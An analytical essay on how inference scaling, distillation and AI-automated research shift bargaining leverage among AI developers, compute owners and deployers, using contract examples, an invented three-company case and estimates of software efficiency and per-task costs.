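# How inference compute and automated AI research change who holds leverage over AI: developers, compute owners or deployers

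## The parties, the kinds of compute and what leverage means

Artificial intelligence reaches its users through companies that depend on one another. Some build the models, some own the chips and buildings that the models run on, and many more pay to deploy finished models. What AI costs and who may use it depend in large part on the terms on which each company supplies or refuses what the others need.

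Two changes in the technology have begun to shift those terms. For years, companies made models more capable chiefly by using more computing power to train them. Models now also gain capability while in use, by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning for longer before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, compares the cost of this in some cases to that of a small training run. The second change is that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the core business plan in the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public to be "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. He noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

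### Developers, compute owners and deployers

A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. *Compute* is computing power from AI chips, and a *compute owner* is a company or state that owns AI chips and data centres, whether it uses them or rents them out. Amazon is a compute owner, and a large share of Anthropic's work runs on its machines. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its products or its own work. Microsoft is a deployer when it sells services that run on the models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Many firms with no other part in the industry are also deployers. Fried reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year.

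OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. They rent most of it from cloud companies.

Developer, owner and deployer are roles, and one company can play several. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner of AI compute, held about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google's DeepMind division develops the Gemini models, and its cloud business rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres near Memphis and develops models through its SpaceXAI division, yet in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also lists a deal under which Google rents 110,000 chips from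 SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the dealings of about 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents. It describes a network rather than a chain, because so many organisations supply one partner and buy from another, and because some of the relationships run in loops. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, supply Anthropic with compute, hold shares in it and compete with it. They also sell its models, and Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their marketplaces. Google's leverage therefore has to be assessed separately for each relationship. It may have a lot of leverage over Anthropic as a supplier of compute and hardly any as a competitor.

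### Chips, data centres and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what a modern model requires. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, while Google and Amazon design their own. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI takes an H100's peak to be 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, so it measures the most that a fleet of chips could do. Actual performance is lower because of slow memory, slow connections and idle hours.

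A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that gives thousands of chips electricity, cooling and fast links to one another. At Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025. They equalled about 470,000 H100s in computing power and could draw more than 600 megawatts, roughly as much as half a million American homes use.

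A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it, which is not true of a data centre. A developer that wants to sell the use of a model without giving it away therefore keeps the weights on machines that it or a trusted partner controls, and lets customers send questions over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* has published the file, so anyone with enough compute can run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

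### Training, inference and research

*Training compute* is used to produce a model, and *inference compute* is used to run one. The two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, much of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, separates inference during training from inference for outside users, and argues that the consequences of using more inference compute depend crucially on which of the two it goes to.

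*Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses for experiments, training runs and its own AI research agents (models that plan and carry out research tasks by themselves), rather than for serving customers.

| What the chips are doing | Training or inference | Research or serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the weights of a new model | Training | Research |
| Generating practice attempts in reinforcement learning | Both | Research |
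| Running AI agents that write and test experiments | Inference | Research |
| Answering a customer's question | Inference | Serving customers |

Final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, account for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample. The figures also measure spending rather than operations, and final runs may make up a larger share of operations because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

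Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and half for serving users. People disagree about how freely a developer can move chips between the two. In an exchange on the newsletter ChinaTalk, the policy analyst Lennart Heim described them as competing for the same supply. A reader objected that research teams get their budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to use all of them, regardless of customer demand. That seems right for any given week, but over a year the developer still has to set those budgets, and chips assigned to customers are not available for research.

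Some inference runs on chips the developer does not control. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, OpenAI probably cannot use those chips for research. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue.

### Three tests of leverage

*Leverage* is the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it cannot replace in time. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few suppliers provide each of AI's inputs, explains that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output made from it. Cen and colleagues write that "dependencies create power," but dependence usually runs both ways. A tenant needs the flat, for example, and the landlord needs the rent. To find out which party can make demands, one has to ask three questions.

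1. Can the holder withhold the thing at all? A contract may forbid it, or a court may. A developer that has published its weights has nothing left to withhold.
2. How long would the other side need to replace it? What counts is the comparison with how long that side can manage without. A three-month search for new chips is harmless to a company with four months' notice and may ruin one with a week's.
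3. What would withholding cost the holder? If the threat would hurt the party that makes it as badly as the party that receives it, the second party has good reason to call the bluff.

The definition covers withholding but not overcharging. Akimitsu gives a reason for this. When an input is a small part of a product's cost, a higher price barely matters, and the main danger is losing the input. Many deployers are in that position. Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on its models in the third quarter of 2026, so most could absorb a doubled bill without much trouble. The reasoning applies less well to developers, because compute is among their largest costs and a steep enough price increase can harm them about as much as losing access.

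### An invented case

Consider three invented companies. Larch, a developer, rents all its chips from Pylon, a cloud company, for $100 million a month. Larch takes in $150 million a month, including $2 million from Tiller, a bank that uses Larch's model to check loan applications.

Pylon has leverage over Larch because it can withhold its chips by ending their contract, which either side can do on three months' notice. Chips are scarce, and Larch would need nine months to find as many elsewhere and adapt its software to them, so it would have no product for six months. It would lose $900 million in revenue and save $600 million in rent, a net loss of $300 million, not counting permanently lost customers and the research it couldn't do. Pylon has other developers waiting, so it would rent out the chips again within a month and lose $100 million. Larch would do well to accept any demand that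 costs it less than about $300 million, and Pylon can expect Larch to believe its threat to withhold the chips.

Once the shortage ends, other clouds have chips to spare, and Larch could move within the three months' notice. Pylon's chips might then sit idle for a year, at a loss of $1.2 billion. Larch, rather than Pylon, can now ask for better terms, even though it still rents every chip it uses from Pylon under the same contract. In a glut, renters find chips sooner and owners take longer to find renters, so the answers to the second and third questions tend to change together.

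Larch's own leverage over the bank is weaker than it looks. If their contract allows, Larch could cut Tiller off in an afternoon and lose little more than 1% of its revenue. But several rivals sell models that check loans about as well. Tiller needs six weeks to test one, and in the meantime its staff can check applications by hand, though slowly. Larch has more leverage if the bank has dismissed the people who knew how to do that work and Larch's model is so far ahead that no other will do. Tiller must then wait until a rival catches up.

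Tiller can stop paying, but that would barely affect Larch. A bigger customer, or several acting together, would have more effect. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who can influence whom in AI supply chains, describes large business users as having notable influence over their suppliers. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

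The bank also depends on Pylon, although it has no contract with Pylon, has never dealt with it and may not know it exists. If Pylon cuts off Larch, the loan checks stop too.

Real contracts differ a good deal on the first question. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, under which its payments are set to reach $3.1 billion a month, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice, much as in the invented case. Fried puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $637 billion. These run for years and include minimum payments regardless of how much capacity the company uses, whereas many of its customers pay only for what they use, with no minimum. Anthropic's customers can therefore withhold money from it far more easily than it can withhold money from its suppliers. A long contract presumably binds the supplier too, which helps the buyer when chips are scarce.

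### Decisive leverage and political power

*Decisive leverage* is leverage that the other parties together cannot offset before it takes effect. Pylon has far less than this, even during the shortage. Rival clouds, chipmakers and Larch's customers could together find Larch some chips, and Pylon's advantage would end after nine months anyway. To have decisive leverage, a party would have to control every workable substitute or get what it wanted before anyone could build one.

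Leverage over business partners is also different from political power. Pylon can extract money from Larch, and perhaps a say in whom Larch serves, but that does not enable it to pass a law, defy a court or stop a government from seizing its data centres. Leverage becomes political power only through further steps, such as the company using its profits to influence officials, or a government coming to rely on its service so heavily that it will not risk being refused. The older literature that Akimitsu reviews includes such steps. In the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 account, a large state gains power over smaller trading partners by deliberately steering commerce towards them and then exploiting their dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with market power can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to want it, but the firm still has to seek it. In Henry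 Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 work, the power belongs to the state with jurisdiction over a chokepoint. On that view, a compute owner's government might use leverage that the owner could not use for itself.

Supplying a company does not by itself give the supplier control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no votes, held mainly by the company's strategic business partners. Any leverage those partners have over Anthropic has to come from what they supply or buy.

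### The two forecasts

One forecast is that compute owners will dominate, because what AI can do will increasingly depend on how many copies of a model one can run and for how long. Developers and deployers would then have to accept compute owners' terms, regardless of who built the best model.

The rival forecast is that the developer with the best model will dominate, because that model will speed up work on its successor. In this software feedback loop, AI would improve AI software without new chips. The developer's lead would grow faster than others could offset with more compute, and compute owners would end up bargaining for access to its models.

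## How running a model longer or in more copies adds capability

Both forecasts depend on what a company can gain by spending more compute on a model it already has. The company can let the model reason for longer before answering, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, run it as an agent on a long task, or run many copies at once. All four methods have limits that more chips do not always remove.

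### Longer reasoning

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each, so a model that answers a hard question immediately does very little computation to work out the answer. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often in thousands of tokens, which lets it split up the problem, try an approach, find a mistake and go back.

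OpenAI showed the effect in September 2024 when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score from roughly 20% to 80%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds a similar rise for several other models and tests. The returns diminish quickly. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 30 percentage points, so a model that starts with one unit of compute requires 9 more units for the first 30 points and another 90 for the next 30.

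Some models stop improving well before 80%, however long they think, and raising that limit takes research rather than more chips. Extra thinking helps most on questions where a person would also have to reason methodically or for a long time, and where someone can check the answer. It does little when the model never learned the fact in question.

### Many attempts, keeping the best

Suppose a model solves a problem one time in twenty. If its attempts are independent, twenty of them give a 64% chance that at least one is right, and sixty give 95%. (The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k, for k attempts that each succeed with probability p.) In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts are not fully independent.

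Extra attempts also help only if someone or something can pick out the right one. A machine can do this with almost no compute for a computer program with good tests or a proof in a formal language. Choosing among research plans takes judgement, and a judge who picks no better than chance gains nothing from having twenty attempts instead of one.

Models are still weak judges. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one test, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Generating more designs does not help if none of them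 is any good, and if a model cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, it cannot pick out the good ones either.

Repeated attempts may explain some of what looks like better reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force guessing produces a curve much like the one OpenAI published for o1. Its author guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's figures give little evidence either way.

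### Long agent runs

An agent uses a model repeatedly: it reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster on AI rules by Caparelli Piochi, describes how a single task can take hundreds of calls to the model. Errors accumulate along the way. An agent with a 10% chance each hour of making a mistake it cannot recover from will finish a ten-hour task about 35% of the time and a twenty-hour task about 12%. More compute helps if the agent uses it to catch its mistakes in time.

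Running a model longer or in more copies may not help if the model lacks a necessary skill. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The older, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol was also run repeatedly and failed every time.

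People also disagree most about the cost of long runs. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates hourly costs from a METR chart that compares spending with the length of task an agent can finish half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. At its most economical, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 for each hour of human work it replaced, but $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. Ord warns that the OpenAI prices were estimates and may be several times too high. His method probably overstates the other costs too, because the chart shows the cap on spending per task, and a few very long tasks can raise the cap while a typical one costs much less.

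A larger bill doesn't prove that AI is becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses the term inference scaling only for gains that come from spending more *as a fraction of what a person would cost*. If an engineer earns $120 an hour, an agent that spends $1.20 on a task that would take the engineer an hour, and $48 on one that would take 40 hours, costs 1% as much as the engineer both times. It uses 40 times the compute on the second task because that task is 40 times as big.

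### More copies at once

Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the number at "millions" in 2024. Copies suit work that divides easily, such as reading ten thousand insurance claims. They help less when each step depends on the one before. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, a hundred copies finish the project about nine times faster than one copy would, and a million copies finish it less than ten times faster. The copies also have to read one another's results, which uses compute, and they are likely to share blind spots.

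### What a fixed budget buys

Training is mostly a one-off cost, while longer thinking costs money at every use. Ord adds the two up as follows, leaving out constant factors:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the text the model learns from, d the number of answers it gives and I the number of tokens per answer. The first term, N × D, covers *pre-training*, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. With rough figures for a model like GPT-4 (a trillion weights, ten trillion tokens of text and a thousand tokens per answer), answering takes more compute than pre-training after ten billion answers. Popular models give that many. A single agent task with 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each uses only three million tokens,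 far fewer than the ten trillion needed to match pre-training.

Part of the cost of better training also recurs whenever the model runs. Developers who want ten times the pre-training compute usually make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text, and the larger model then costs about three times as much to run.

Larch, the invented developer, answers 20 million questions a day at one cent each. Suppose it can get the same improvement either by spending $50 million on further training that leaves the model's size unchanged, or by letting the model think ten times as long, at ten cents an answer. Longer thinking adds $1.8 million a day, so after four weeks it has cost more than the training would have. But a hospital with a thousand hard questions, which would never pay $50 million for a better model, can get the longer thinking for an extra $90.

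On a fixed budget, running more copies of a model means running each for less time. If one copy costs $2 an hour to run, $1 million pays for 500 copies for six weeks or 50,000 copies for ten hours. If each copy reasons for ten times as long at every step, the same money pays for a tenth as many steps.

### When the extra compute goes into use

Ord's February 2025 paper distinguishes inference for users from inference inside training and concludes that the two have nearly opposite consequences. In the first scenario, training would grow slowly and models would improve by thinking longer each time someone uses them.

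The first systems that match people at a job would be expensive to run. If they need 100 times the inference compute of an equally able model that learned its skill in training, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks on release day. At first, the systems may cost more than the people they match. In that case, their developer would have no quick profits to put into more chips, and researchers and governments would get some time to study the systems before they have much effect.

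Open-weight models would matter less, because users who get the trained weights for free still have to pay for the compute to run them. A thief who steals a closed model's weights would also have to pay for compute to run it on a large scale. In both cases, a good deal of power shifts from whoever has the weights to whoever has the chips.

The industry might also become less concentrated. Like software companies, AI companies have had large upfront costs and small costs for each new customer, which favours a few big firms. If each answer is expensive, size gives less of an advantage. Data centres could also be smaller and more scattered, because training largely requires all the chips to be in one place but answering questions does not. Governments would then find it harder to follow AI development by watching the biggest sites.

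Rules based on training compute would miss some capable models. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual inference. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is a real but less extreme example. Caparelli Piochi estimates that it was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it matched o1's reported performance.

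### When the extra compute goes into training

A developer can instead use the inference compute to train its next model. It runs the current model at length on many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains a successor to produce answers of that quality with less computation. The developer can then repeat the process with the successor. Ord calls the long runs *amplification* and the training *distillation*.

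His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google's DeepMind described in 2017. It began with an untrained network whose suggested moves were only guesses. For each move, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the play much better but took much more computation. After 25,000 such games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

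Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, at an Elo rating of 5,185. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The final network still reached 3,055 without any search, which is about the level of a professional. This means that much of the skill that had once required a compute-intensive search was now in the network's weights.

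If this worked as well for language models, the consequences for leverage would largely reverse. The developer would pay for the thinking once and own a model that gives good answers cheaply, so it could run many copies as soon as training ended. The first human-level systems could be cheap to run. The weights would be more valuable to a thief, and a developer that published them would give away much more. Compute owners would still be paid for the training, but they would have less control over each later use.

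Ord puts more weight on secrecy and speed. Inference inside training counts towards the EU's limit, so the model would cross it, but the duties begin only when a company puts the model on the market. Until then a developer could improve its best model a great deal without outsiders knowing. Less dramatically, developers might use the good answers as additional text for pre-training. That would relieve a shortage of high-quality data and let the older kind of scaling, with its big training runs and data centres, continue.

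Go is a favourable case because its rules determine who has won. With language models, the process might stall after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work almost only in mathematics and programming.

### What changed between February and October 2025

Eight months later Ord published a revised version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). It keeps the same two branches but weakens most of the conclusions. In this version, longer thinking only "somewhat" reduces the importance of open-weight models and of guarding weights. Ord also adds an exception for people who want a few very good answers, for example about making a biological weapon. They can pay for a lot of thinking on each answer, so longer thinking makes more models dangerous for that purpose, including stolen and open-weight ones.

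Ord wrote in February that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute, but in October he wrote that it complicates the approach. He argues that the most capable models will probably still have had a lot of training, and that regulators can also test models with plenty of inference. He is more pessimistic about export rules for chips and checks on cloud customers, which he expects to become less effective if many more suppliers can provide useful inference.

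Ord's claim about repeated amplification and distillation changed most. In February he wrote that the method might lead to "explosive growth" in capabilities. By October he had softened this to "more rapid growth" and added that nobody had yet seen a developer make it work for language models, which "should give pause". He also moved the level at which training supposedly stalled from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This seems a significant concession because the deployment branch assumes that trained models improve slowly.

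### What has happened since

Ord's measurements in late 2025 suggested that recent AI gains depend on more expensive use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model that he took to be its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points came from better answers at the same length, and the other 28 came from thinking up to 30 times longer. Across three tests, longer thinking accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and both are now old.

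Ord then asked whether more reinforcement learning, which already uses a simple form of inference during training, could take over. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning is needed to match the gain from 100 times as much inference when the model is used. Developers could make the early increases because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. By July 2025, xAI was spending about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have multiplied the model's total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would require many times more tokens per answer.

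Prices in 2026 partly support his view. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured what models cost per task. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 at its lowest reasoning setting and $3.26 at its highest. At the highest setting it tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $7.63. A budget of $1 million bought about 1.2 million tasks from Astra at the low setting, 307,000 at the high one or 131,000 from Fable 5.1. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 also cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Some buyers already have to go without the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the newer Fable 5.2 is too expensive to justify for many tasks.

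The large increase in token use is harder to find. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol while using fewer tokens, and it used a third as many on coding tasks. It cost about 60% more per task on the general index because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. The higher price could reflect a larger model, but it could also reflect scarce chips or a bigger profit margin.

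Costs then fell quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and its list price was 20% lower. We would expect these lower costs if OpenAI trained Sol on Astra's costly answers, but a customer couldn't tell this apart from more efficient software or a price cut. But on Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve, and GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-6.1 Sol.

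Reinforcement learning has improved models most on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautions that this may not be true of tasks whose answers are harder to check. A developer that cannot tell which of its model's answers are good cannot pick the best of many attempts, and does not know which ones to use to train the next model.

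Both of Ord's branches seem to have happened, often one after the other. The best performance is expensive at first, and everyone who wants it pays for the compute at each use. Some months later, a cheaper model performs about as well. It is less clear whether any developer is repeating amplification and distillation as quickly as DeepMind did with Go, because this can't be inferred from published prices. How much deployers pay depends heavily on how long they can wait. One that waited from September to November could get GPT-6 Astra's overall performance for about a seventh of the cost.

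## How much compute a better model is worth

A developer with better software gets more out of each chip, and a rival with worse software can try to compensate by using more chips. Companies that own compute need not care much who has the best model if a modest number of extra chips is enough, but they have to bargain for access to that model if no realistic number would be.

### Turning a lead into chips

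*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new training method produces an equally capable model with half the operations, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

Suppose software efficiency improves by a factor g each year. Over L months it improves by g^(L/12), so a follower whose software is L months old needs g^(L/12) times the leader's physical compute to have the same effective compute. With g = 3 and L = 6, the multiple is about 1.7. If Larch, the invented developer, trains its next model on 10,000 chips, a rival six months behind needs about 17,000 for the same length of time. If software progress becomes twice as fast, efficiency triples every six months, and the same rival needs 3 times the compute, or 30,000 chips.

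Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A developer whose training compute grows at that rate multiplies it by 1.7 in about four months and by 3 in about eight. But the leader's compute grows too, so the follower's has to grow faster for it to catch up.

People often talk about the pace of AI progress as a whole doubling, which would take more than a doubling in the pace of software progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that software is only one of the two factors in effective compute. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. METR's measurements at Anthropic would imply roughly that speedup. With a starting g of 3, a six-month lead would then be worth about as much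 as having 4 to 5 times the compute.

All these calculations assume that the follower stays six months behind. If software progress doubles for both the leader and the follower, the gap shrinks to three months and the follower still needs only 1.7 times the leader's compute.

### How fast software improves

Nobody knows g precisely. In February 2026, Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Most of the central estimates for language models are between 3 and 20 times a year, and the error ranges run from about 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

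Researchers usually get these figures by finding successive models that reach the same score with less training compute. There are few such models, and developers often keep their compute secret, so a single pair can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency per year, an error that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against.

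Tadepalli (2026) gets a lower figure, about 2.5 times a year, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling one estimate for running models with three for training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much faster rate, with the compute needed to match an existing model halving every two months. A reader on LessWrong objects that this result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient software, so later models could beat them easily without being much more efficient than the best models of the time.

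That objection matters for leverage. A follower trying to catch up with the leader today has to offset the leader's efficiency gains, and 60 is probably far too high an estimate of those gains. A follower that only wants to match a model already on the market may do much better, particularly if that model was inefficient.

| Yearly improvement in software (g) | Compute needed to offset a six-month lead | The same, if software progress doubles in pace | Lead that twice the compute offsets |
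|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 60 times | 2 months |

If g is between 3 and 10, a six-month lead is worth about two to three times the compute. A large cloud company could find that much for a project it cared about. But if g is 10 and software progress then doubles in pace, the company would need ten times the compute to make up for the same lead, and it would struggle to find that much quickly.

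### The falling price of the same performance

Deployers don't train models, so they care about what a given result costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines historical prices per token with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It compares models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For the same score, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On software engineering it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its uncertainty range includes an increase.

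A deployer stuck with six-month-old technology would therefore pay about two to three times as much for the same result. Besides software, part of that gap comes from better chips, which the deployer can also buy, and part from competition between sellers. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any cloud company can host them. On the science questions, their cost fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, or 3.2 after adjusting for cheaper hardware. With g at 3.2, a six-month lead in software is worth 1.8 times the compute for running a model, close to the first estimate for training.

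The average also combines very different rates of decline for easy and hard questions. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest science scores, and by a factor of 1.7 among those with the lowest. A six-month delay would make a deployer pay 5.6 times as much for the same score in the first group and 1.3 times as much in the second.

Meanwhile, the cost of getting the *record* score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much as before.

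A cheaper model said to have "the same performance" as an earlier flagship can still be much worse at some tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the capability of a flagship model from 2 to 12 months earlier now costs about 20% of the flagship price per token. Its example is GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's July 2026 range. But Luna scored 41.3% on a test of recall from long texts, against 81.5% for the previous quarter's flagship, so a deployer that mainly uses models to read long contracts would not regard the two as equal.

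### Why the rate changes with scale

Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some better methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. The formula leaves this out because it treats software and chips as separate factors, so that a better method saves everyone the same proportion. The experiments compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations. If it is roughly right, much of the historical rise in efficiency came from using a few good methods at ever larger scale.

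A small developer with the leader's methods would then gain less than the formula predicts. A company with a huge number of chips but outdated methods would also be worse off, because the extra compute it needs grows with the size of the model it is trying to match. Each side therefore has more to gain from a deal with the other than the formula predicts.

Distilling a large model's answers into a smaller model complicates the figures further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, as Epoch AI recounts. That is usually counted as a more than thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, but the count leaves out the compute used to train the original model. Copying a model's answers also doesn't take a follower beyond that model. Followers that catch up this way need access to the leader's answers, which extra chips can't provide.

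### Tasks that an older model cannot do

Some tasks may require a better model, however much compute is available. Standard economic models of research add up everyone's effort into a single quantity. Tadepalli notes that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates *efficiency*, the amount of work a chip does on tasks that AI can perform, from *capability*, the share of tasks AI can perform at all. If AI cannot perform a task, using more compute on it produces nothing.

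In Tadepalli's model, a research staff of size L that has unlimited compute can produce at most

L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that the AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli's main estimate for σ is 0.61. If the AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute multiplies the staff's output by at most 5.9. If a better model can do three quarters of them, the limit rises to 35. The staff with the better model can reach 5.9 with AI labour equal to only about five times its own, while the other staff could not exceed it with all the chips in the world. These numbers depend heavily on σ, which might be anywhere from 0 to 0.83, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

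AISI's test on its hardest simulated network looks like a real threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI puts the median cost at $168. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra. With g between 3 and 60, a four-month lead is worth 1.4 to 3.9 times the compute, so the formula implies that the older model could do the same job for roughly $240 to $660.

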